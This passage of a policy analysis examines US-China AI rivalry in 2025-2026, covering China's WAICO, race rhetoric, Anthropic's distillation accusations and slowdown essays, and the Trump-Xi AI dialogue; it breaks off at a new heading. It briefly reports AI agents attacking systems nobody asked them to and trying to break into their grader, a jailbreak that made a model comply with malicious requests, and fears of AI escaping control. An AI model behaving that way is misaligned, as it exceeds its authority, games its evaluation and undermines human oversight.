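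On 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twelve of them were Asian and ten were African, and the others included Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Serbia and Belarus (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Eight more joined soon afterwards, and the organisation had still not settled who would lead it or how it would be run (SESEC, *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*). Iran, Vietnam, Sudan, Togo and Brunei signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

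In late October the foreign ministry was still inviting countries to join, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). By late 2026 China had dozens of signatures and a headquarters city, but the organisation had so far produced few rules or projects. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies have not been especially successful. She thinks this offer is more attractive than most, but wants to see a broader range of countries sign before calling it a success.

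### What Beijing does with race talk

Chinese officials use American talk of dominance mainly to win over developing countries. They argue that a few rich countries and companies want to keep AI for themselves, and that China will share it. In September 2026, at a Peking University workshop with participants from 37 countries, Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin described what might happen if a few countries and firms could "monopolize AI resources" and the "law of the jungle" prevailed. Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026) reported the speech and noted that China had founded the new organisation to help the Global South.

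Liu did not have to name the United States, because its announced race for unchallenged dominance makes the accusation of monopoly easier to believe. Ministers from countries without a leading AI company also have practical reasons to listen. Schaefer describes these countries as priced out of the best American models and wary of following rules they did not help write. Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, thinks Washington is inclined to dismiss Beijing's language about equality and diversity, but that Beijing is addressing other audiences.

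State media and official spokespeople also contrast the race with "AI for all". In *A new paradigm*, an August 2025 opinion piece in China Daily, Liu (2025) presented the governance plan as the joint work of China and "global partners". Ten months later, Global Times presented Mao Ning's remarks about AI rivalry as a response to Western media "hype". The official transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), shows that a CCTV reporter asked the question, citing unnamed Western media on a US–China AI race. Mao used her answer to promote the upcoming conference in Shanghai.

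CCTV did something similar on 16 July, the day of the signing. Its reporter asked about claims that China was courting the Global South to gain dominance in AI, and about The Economist's warning that Chinese open-source AI was a trap, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026). AFP had asked about Vance because his speech was news. But when a state broadcaster brings up foreign talk of a race on the eve of a Chinese conference, the ministry probably welcomes the question and may have known it was coming, which would make race talk useful to Beijing as well as annoying.

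Within China, American ambition serves as a reason for self-reliance. At the 2026 conference, Xi objected to overstretching national security while Huawei displayed its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a powerful AI computing system, as PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* reports. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, linked American ambition to self-reliance more directly in his September article. The argument rests mostly on the chip controls, but American talk of dominance strengthens it, because a Chinese official can argue that if America wants to stay unchallenged, no concession will get the controls lifted for good.

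Chinese diplomats have since presented self-reliance as something every country deserves. In October 2026 Guo said that each country had a right to the basic capabilities for "independent AI development". This argument lets China both defend its own technology programme and promote its help to other countries, though a country that builds its AI on Chinese models may only be replacing one foreign supplier with another.

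### An appeal against exclusive groups

On 16 November 2026 Mao called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and said there should be "no drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings". *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development*, a short UA.News report based on the Turkish agency Anadolu, presents the remarks as a general appeal at a time of growing competition. A reader could easily take them for a reply to talk of an AI race.

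Mao was answering a question about a declaration on protecting AI supply chains and infrastructure, which the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, had signed in San Francisco the day before. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that the declaration does not name China but refers to keeping sensitive technologies from "hostile actors". The Commerce Department released a rule the same day to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in third countries' data centres.

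Mao's words were nearly the same as Guo's after Paris, 21 months earlier. Guo was responding to a speech, while Mao was responding to ten governments that had made commitments and proposed working groups to carry them out. Because the ministry answered both in much the same way, its public answers can't show whether it considers American talk or American action the bigger problem.

### China's own talk of leading

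American officials can fairly object that China also wants to win, as the State Council's 2017 plan made clear. Schaefer describes the new organisation as a way to compete with the United States over global governance and to get developing countries to use Chinese AI. She calls the popularity of free Chinese models a "once-in-a-generation opportunity to cultivate global dependency" on Chinese technology. David Sacks defined winning in almost the same way, but with the world relying on American technology.

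China's promise to share may not last either. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies cites media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some open-source models, perhaps to stop know-how from leaking. Schaefer adds that Chinese companies will need more revenue as training costs rise, which makes giving models away less attractive. But Xi renewed the commitment to open source in July 2026.

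Costigan doubts that China would put equality and cultural diversity ahead of its politics. Taiwan is building a language model on its own government's data, its minority languages and traditional Chinese characters to depend less on Chinese models. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting this, whatever it promises about respecting other cultures.

The two governments still describe their goals differently. China's stated aim of being the world's main centre of innovation leaves more room for other countries to do well than the American aim of unchallenged dominance. That makes China's phrasing easier for foreign governments to accept, which benefits Beijing even where the two policies are alike.

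### Did the plan weaken Chinese advocates of safety?

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, was in Shanghai for the conference when the American plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan, with its first line about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China trying to advocate safety guardrails.

Suppose a Chinese official drafts a rule requiring companies to test new models for dangerous behaviour before release, and the companies complain that testing takes a month. Normally the official can say that a month does not matter. Once the White House has announced a race, the companies can reply that the Americans will use that month to get ahead. The official then has to argue that safety is worth falling behind for, and may look naive or even disloyal. American lobbyists made the same kind of argument about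 China when they opposed California's bill on safety testing.

Advocates also lose hope that the rival will adopt similar safety rules, which makes their own proposals harder to defend. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists Washington's emphasis on opportunity over safety, and hawkish attitudes in both countries, among the obstacles facing China's AI safety association. Carnegie thinks the Chinese government backed the association mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. If so, American indifference to those discussions would remove much of the association's purpose.

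The remark supports only a little of this. It comes from one unnamed person, as Samm Sacks recalled it months later and Transformer paraphrased it in an article that criticises race talk. The speaker may have been sincere, but a Chinese participant talking to an American visitor also had some reason to blame Washington. A bigger problem is that the plan was three days old when the conference opened, too new for anyone to have lost an argument over a particular rule because of it. The participant was probably describing a change of mood or predicting trouble.

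The remark must also have been more about the plan's framing than its full contents. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House supported research into how AI systems work internally, tests for dangerous abilities and protection against biological threats. A Chinese advocate of guardrails could have quoted those passages. The opening line seems to have made them less useful, though the plan also removed American regulations, which would have hurt the advocate's case whatever the plan was called.

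Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, similarly told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". Her view carries some weight because she works with the people in question, but she did not name a Chinese rule that anyone had dropped or weakened. Carnegie wrote its list a month before the plan came out, and it also blamed causes inside China, where leaders put economic growth first and might have limited interest in catastrophic risks anyway.

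Safety featured prominently at the conference. AI Safety in China's *World AI Conference Recap* reports that the safety association held the conference's first plenary session on AI safety. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, warned there that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. Chinese and foreign scientists signed a statement calling for red lines. But the organisers had presumably arranged all this before 23 July, so it is poor evidence of the plan's effect.

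Events over the following year are better evidence, and most of them go against the participant's worry. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration's revised safety framework added the danger of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence. At the July 2026 conference Xi spoke of "loss of control", which Arcesati calls his first known mention of that risk for AI in particular. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group notes that Chinese leaders used to mention safety near the end of their speeches, or briefly among other topics, but Xi now placed it prominently and called for an early warning system. Schaefer expects more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can publish.

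Race talk may still have done harm by slowing Chinese safety policy. Arcesati also finds it unclear whether Xi means the dangers that Western safety researchers worry about, since "control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control or to a preference for domestic technology. But the strong claim that American talk of dominance silenced Chinese advocates of safety does not fit what Chinese leaders said and published afterwards.

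Lu's explanation of the change even suggests that competition may have helped. When Chinese models were well behind, officials thought the dangers of the most powerful systems were distant. Now that those models are close to the best American ones, Beijing wants to look like a credible leader to foreign governments and scientists who worry about AI, and in the markets where the two countries compete. An American government that talks about winning leaves that role open. But a country can fill it largely through speeches and conferences, and Lu notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the companies that build the underlying models. Rules of that kind would slow Chinese companies the most in a race.

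## Anthropic's 2026 warnings about China and the calls to slow AI down

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using its Claude models to train their own. In May it argued for an American lead of one to two years over China. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down because AI was becoming dangerous, and asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China. Chinese officials and scholars had to decide whether to believe a warning from a company that wanted China to stay behind. They attacked the request to restrict chips, but several of them shared Amodei's fear about AI.

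### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax got access anyway through resellers that ran networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

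The companies then sent Claude many similar prompts and collected the answers to train their own models. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced examples of reasoning to train on. Others asked for censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for a little over 150,000, or about 1 percent. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

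Anthropic used the accusation to defend the chip controls against people who took the rapid progress of Chinese AI as evidence that the controls were failing. It said that this progress depended in significant part on American models, and that distillation on such a scale itself requires advanced chips. Both claims may be true, but together they make the case for the controls hard to refute, because the controls can be credited if Chinese models fall behind and distillation can be blamed if they catch up.

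ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a December 2026 analysis, estimates how much Chinese companies gain by following American ones. It puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American models, and 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is only part of this advantage. Chinese companies can also read about American methods, copy techniques that American companies have already shown to be efficient, or benefit from stolen secrets.

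On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a similar accusation, describing "aggressive, malicious" efforts by Chinese developers. China's commerce ministry called the claim groundless and said many AI companies use distillation, the Los Angeles Times reports.

Anthropic agrees that distillation is common, since leading companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It complained about fake accounts and broken terms of service, and the ministry's reported answer does not address either. Outsiders cannot easily check the evidence, because most of it comes from Anthropic's own records. But some people in China have described the practice openly. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" that the country's AI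 companies depend on.

### A lead of 12 to 24 months

"2028" came out on 14 May, the month of President Trump's visit to Beijing, and describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington has tightened the chip controls and stopped most distillation, so American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. When an American company makes a major advance that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington has not acted, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China's economy and armed forces have adopted AI faster than America's.

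Anthropic thinks the first scenario is possible because China lacks computing power. It cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will provide only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. China has partly made up for this by getting around the export controls. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The controls covered chip sales but not remote use, a gap the Commerce Department moved to close in November.

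Anthropic also repeats Amodei's 2025 argument that a large lead leaves time for safety, and adds that a close contest would make governments put off regulation. It says Chinese companies already take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI developers had published any safety test results by 2025. In an American government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

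These figures are good evidence that Chinese safeguards were weaker, but they do not show that a larger American lead would strengthen them. A Chinese company that was further behind and had fewer chips might use even less of its computing power for testing.

Anthropic warns that calling the competition a "race" falsely implies a finish line. It expects a continuing contest over who shapes the rules of an AI-enabled world. The correction is sensible, but the same paper calls the contest "in large part a race for compute" and ends by supporting people who want democracies to be "winning in 2028".

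Anthropic's preferred scenario closely resembles what Beijing means by containment. In it, Chinese AI companies have almost no foreign customers outside a narrow group of autocracies, and the United States uses its lead to influence what Beijing does on trade as well as AI. A Chinese official would find little comfort in this, even though Anthropic says it respects the Chinese people and is worried about authoritarian governments.

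### Slowing down by the size of the lead

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

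Amodei had thought earlier proposals for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He now believed an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger, but he did not want companies to stop training models.

His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee has, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination would be legally difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with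 authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

In *The Race to What?*, a critical commentary, Bauschard (2026) explains that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over China. If Chinese developers are seven months behind, American companies can take about seven months of extra care before China catches up. If Chinese developers were two years behind, the Americans could take much longer. For Amodei, holding China back is therefore part of the safety plan.

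He agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. He wrote that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and that even if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wanted stricter chip controls and action against distillation, and expected both measures to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years.

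But Amodei also wrote that slowing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China", because China has by far the most advanced AI of any autocracy. A wider lead would give American companies more time but could not stop a Chinese company from eventually building the same dangerous system. He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down.

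### What officials and state media answered

President Trump rejected slowing down, while the Chinese government mainly objected to what Amodei had written about China. On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes his remarks as an objection to the dire warnings about China, and in the remarks reported Guo did not deny that AI is dangerous.

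The *Global Times* was harsher. In an editorial the day before, it called Amodei's plan a "silent AI Cold War" (quoted in Laurie Chen, *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*, Reuters). It accused him of trying to preserve an American monopoly and keep China out of global AI governance. The complaint about governance had some basis, since companies in democracies could agree on standards without any Chinese company taking part. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) raises a related worry that decisions by the two leading powers could determine how other countries govern AI.

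The editorial also warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". Anthropic had argued nearly the opposite in February, warning that distillation gives Chinese companies powerful abilities without the safeguards. Both arguments assume that AI could escape human control, or do great harm, if its developers lack experience with safety. They differ on whether to include those developers or deny them access to the technology.

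The article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, appeared on the same day as the editorial. He complained about foreign technology controls, but also called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI's security risks. Chen almost certainly wrote the article before Amodei's essay came out, so it is better evidence than the editorial that the government was worried about AI for its own reasons.

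Not all state-owned media treated the essay as an attack. On 15 September the news site The Paper published *三巨头齐踩刹车，AI扩张会减速吗* (2026) ("Three giants hit the brakes together: will AI's expansion slow?"). It opened with misbehaving AI agents, a former Anthropic employee's warning of disaster and Amodei's appeal, much as a Western newspaper might have done. What Chinese readers learned about the essay depended on the outlet, as it had with Amodei's January essay, "The Adolescence of Technology".

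### What Chinese experts suspected

The *Global Times* also asked several Chinese experts about the essay, and the *People's Daily* website carried the resulting article, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The reporters counted 12 mentions of China in the essay. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology policy, thought Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead over it.

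Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, thought Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American technology to protect Anthropic's commercial advantage. Anthropic sells access to models that it keeps private, and free Chinese models are challenging it on cost and performance.

Liu Shaoshan, a robotics specialist in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, was suspicious of talk about AI's dangers in general. He argued that if people believe AI will decide national security or the future of civilisation, they start treating an AI company as strategic infrastructure rather than an ordinary business. In his view, that raises the company's value and makes it harder for competitors to enter the market. But Liu also said people should take AI's long-term risks seriously.

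American critics said much the same. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race it wanted to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War. Because such criticism was easy to find in English, Chinese state media could present their own suspicion as widely shared.

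The criticism sometimes became stronger as outlets repeated it. The *Global Times* report quoted The Atlantic as writing that sceptics saw the essay as "an elaborate marketing pitch". Three days later ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), a summary of that report, presented the charge as The Atlantic's own opinion, so its readers would think that a leading American magazine had taken Beijing's side.

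### The November essays and the Hong Kong forum

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would require companies to assess risks, test their models and admit outside evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei again rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Despite two months of Chinese criticism, he kept his position on chips, restating his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He praised the incident channel that Washington and Beijing had agreed to set up in September.

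Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a proposal on 30 November. According to The Next Web, they wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, several of China's best-known AI advisers responded to US calls to slow frontier AI research. Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. He said that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*), and he did not think one concern or another justified holding AI back.

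Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, objected to letting powerful people with vested interests set the pace. He compared AI to civil aviation, which combines strict safety rules with constant innovation, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, agreed with the Americans that recursive self-improvement had already begun, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

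The table compares their proposals with Amodei's.

| Subject | Amodei | Speakers in Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| What to restrain | The rate at which the most capable models improve | Gao: only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals |
| Who should set the pace | Laws, and agreements among companies | Gong: evidence and market forces |
| Warning signs | Outside evaluators inside each company | Xue: companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it |
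| Accidents | Evaluators report them; a channel between Washington and Beijing | Gong: mandatory reporting, with shared definitions of an AI accident |

The Chinese speakers rejected a general slowdown but accepted much of the reasoning behind it. Gao's concern about systems that rewrite their own goals resembles Amodei's fears about recursive self-improvement. Xue's remark weakens the case for Gao's narrower approach. If a company cannot tell beforehand which model will exceed its limits, a regulator cannot restrict only the dangerous ones, and slowing all the most capable models becomes more reasonable. Gong's comparison with aviation also implies a slower pace, because airlines cannot fly a new type of aircraft until regulators have certified it, which can take years.

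None of the three was announcing government policy, but their position resembles that of *Qiushi*, whose November warning did not call for slower development either. *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (2026) ("Experts gather in Hong Kong to discuss global AI governance"), by Xie Niu of the state news agency Xinhua, reported speeches about legal frameworks and cooperation between universities, but did not mention the American proposals or the disagreement over them.

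### Can Beijing believe the warning?

Chinese leaders can believe that AI is dangerous without trusting Amodei, because their own scientists have been telling them so since at least 2020. Xi Jinping spoke of loss of control in July 2026. But the leaders still have to judge whether American companies will restrain themselves, because China would take a large risk if it slowed down and those companies did not.

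Amodei and Altman have offered some evidence of restraint. Both said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators. It also postponed the training of its next models by at least six weeks, to January, according to *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság. A company gives up more by postponing a product than by publishing an essay about danger, and the postponement is hard to explain as advertising.

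The six-week delay may not have hurt Anthropic much, however. Világgazdaság reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, only 27 percent of it on serving paying users. Most of the rest paid for training, research and free users, so slower development could improve profits and please investors. The delay was also less than a quarter of the American lead that ChinaTalk estimates.

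Amodei said in January 2025 that America should use part of its lead to make its systems safe, and in September 2026 he asked American companies to do that, while his own company was ahead and about to sell shares. His consistency and the timing of his request are fairly good evidence that he means what he says about safety. But he does not speak for the government or for every American AI company, so his statements are poor evidence of what the United States will do.

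The demand for a lead also gives China a reason to reject the plan, even if its officials agree with Amodei about the risks. If Beijing ordered its companies to slow down alongside the Americans, they would do so from second place, with fewer chips, and Amodei would still want the controls to widen the gap. The plan offers China a safer world but does nothing to make its position in that world more secure.

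The two uses of a lead also conflict. In "2028", a long lead is valuable because America keeps it and bargains from strength, whereas in the September essay it is valuable because American companies can use it up by slowing down. If they used all of it, they would end up in the even race that "2028" warns against. Amodei believes careful coordination can gain time without giving up the lead.

ChinaTalk's analysis suggests he may be right. Suppose Chinese companies gain six months of progress by following American ones. If American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months, the Chinese companies must also wait six months longer for something to copy, so the gap may barely change. Limits on computing power could also set America back less than people expect, because each step forward takes many times more computing power than the one before. If it takes ten times as much, a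 company that gives up half its computing power loses less than a third of a step.

These calculations are uncertain, but they weaken David Sacks's argument, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, that "every month counts". They also suggest that American companies could slow down first, without an agreement with China. Beijing would find such a slowdown easier to believe because it could watch what the companies did before responding. A slowdown would not settle the dispute over chips, since ChinaTalk's estimates depend partly on China's chip shortage.

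Bauschard has a different objection to Amodei's reasoning. When Amodei writes about safety, he worries that AI will escape human control, but when he writes about Chinese power, he assumes AI will obey the Chinese state. Amodei can answer that he considers both outcomes bad, and he does mention the risk that China would lose control of its systems. But the danger of AI escaping control gives the two governments a reason to cooperate, while the danger of AI serving the Chinese state gives them a reason to compete, so it matters a great deal which he thinks more likely.

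Amodei also has to persuade Washington, where many officials oppose any slowdown because they fear that China would overtake the United States. His support for chip controls addresses that fear, and he told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". He would probably lose the American support he needs for a slowdown if he stopped calling for controls, but those calls make his appeal for a slowdown less credible in Beijing.

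### Lizzi Lee's question

Lizzi Lee asked what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's computing power. She told the Associated Press that each country wants to make sure the other cannot control a technology it depends on.

Anthropic's best answer, given in "2028", is that the prospects for productive talks are best when America is well ahead, because American companies then have time to be careful and Washington has leverage over Beijing. Amodei makes a similar argument about companies in his November essay. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", a leading company adopts a safety practice that attracts staff and customers, which pushes its competitors to copy the practice.

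The argument about companies does not easily apply to countries. Anthropic's competitors in California copy its practices because they want the same engineers and customers, but Anthropic does not sell in China. Chinese companies can still adopt the safety methods it publishes, which is a limited form of cooperation. Amodei also concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, and Anthropic's Mythos sped up the field in China.

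Leverage works only if the stronger side is willing to trade. The 2025 deal over chip-design software and rare earth magnets shows that technology controls can be part of a bargain. But "2028" does not name any safety measure China could take to get the chip controls relaxed. If the controls will stay whatever China does, they give Beijing no reason to cooperate.

Washington and Beijing agreed on the incident channel when China was only about half a year behind, a much smaller lead than Anthropic recommends, so recent experience does not support the idea that a large lead is necessary. If Xiaomeng Lu is right, the narrower gap made Chinese leaders take the dangers more seriously. Anthropic could reply that the channel is a modest agreement, and that limiting the pace of AI would take much more pressure.

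Still, the channel partly answers Lee's question. Each government can warn the other about a dangerous accident without handing over chips or falling further behind, much as both could promise in 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Gong Ke wants the two sides to go further and agree on which accidents companies must report.

Slowing AI down together would require far more trust. Amodei would check whether a company keeps its promises by placing outsiders inside it with an employee's access. Applying this to both countries would mean that China has to admit foreign evaluators to DeepSeek and the United States has to consider letting Chinese evaluators into Anthropic.

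## The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Throughout the year Trump and his officials said that America was ahead in AI and had to stay there, and in September he told reporters that he would neither slow down nor share. The two governments still agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel, a line of communication for serious AI accidents. Race talk did not prevent these agreements, even though the president who made them was also talking about the race. By early December neither the dialogue nor the channel had produced much that outsiders could see.

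### Beijing in May

Trump's visit to Beijing revived official talks on AI, which had lapsed after a single round in Geneva in 2024. On his way home he said he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. On 19 May, four days after he left, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments.

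Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, told CNBC during the visit that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Analysts thought he meant criminals or terrorists who might use AI to disrupt the financial system. This was an easy subject to start with because neither government would have to discuss its own armed forces or spies.

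Bessent also said that America could hold such talks because "we are in the lead", and that this lead was why China wanted to discuss guardrails. He hoped to build American values into best practices for AI and spread those practices around the world. Chinese officials agreed to the dialogue, even though they could have taken his remarks as an invitation to accept American rules from second place.

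### No brakes and no sharing

On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks, and their teams also discussed AI. Xinhua's report, which China Daily ran as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentioned the AI discussion only in its last sentence. The commerce ministry later called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

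Trump did little to prepare the public for an agreement. On 24 September, the day of the Washington summit, he said that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Two days later he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He also said that a country in the lead does not open up its work to the other side. He put the American lead at one to two years, well above other estimates that autumn of about half a year.

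By the time he spoke, the White House had published a list of its agreements with China, including two on AI.

### Two accounts of the Washington summit

The White House released its fact sheet late on 25 September, and the Chinese foreign ministry published an eight-point list the next day. The table compares the two, drawing on The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), reports from CBS News and Mint, and an AFP report in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

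| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits; next exchange by November | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits; next exchange in November |
| Accidents | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
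| Military crises | Faster work on crisis communication | The same, plus a memorandum that the two sides have agreed to sign |

The accounts of the dialogue and the channel match almost word for word, so officials probably agreed on the text beforehand. CBS News attributes the memorandum on military crises only to the Chinese side. The memorandum could matter for AI, though it is not specifically about it, because incidents with unmanned vehicles have become more frequent in the western Pacific. Susan Thornton, a former American diplomat, makes this point in NCAFP's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), a collection of short essays by American and Chinese specialists. If a Chinese drone boat rammed an American ship, commanders on both sides would need to find out quickly whether anyone had ordered it.

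The clearest disagreement was over what to call AI. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake, and he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" his alternative. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "attaches importance" to the American position, and that all parties could discuss the question and seek consensus. Chinese officials went on saying "AI", and the ministry's reply implies there was no consensus yet, although the White House had announced one.

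The ministry avoided embarrassing Trump without adopting his term. The difference in terms could cause confusion later. Trump's officials use "superintelligence" for AI in general, but an "SI incident" would be very rare if the word had its usual meaning.

Foreign minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

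On 28 September a reporter asked whether China was changing its stance on global AI governance, since a dialogue between two countries seemed closer to the American approach. Guo Jiakun answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel, and that talking to Washington was part of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). A private arrangement with Washington could make China's promises to the developing countries in its new AI organisation look insincere.

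### Bessent's agenda for the dialogue

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and to warn each other directly about serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He hoped this would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but said nobody should have illusions about the differences between the countries. He said the American aim in the wider relationship was "to de-risk, not to decouple" (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)).

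In May Bessent had talked mainly about keeping AI away from criminals and terrorists. Now he was proposing to discuss how each country's companies test their models, which is more useful and more sensitive. Rivals can share some testing methods fairly safely, because knowing how to test whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon reveals little about how to build the model. But an engineer who explains how a model failed a test may also reveal what it can do, which would conflict with Trump's refusal to open anything up.

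Six days after the speech, Beijing responded to the new American rule on remote use of advanced chips and to the ten-country supply-chain declaration. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the chip rule. When a reporter asked whether the declaration would affect the coming summit, Mao Ning said of the summit only that the two sides were in contact, according to the Chinese business news site Yicai. The summit went ahead three days later.

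### Shenzhen and an unwritten understanding

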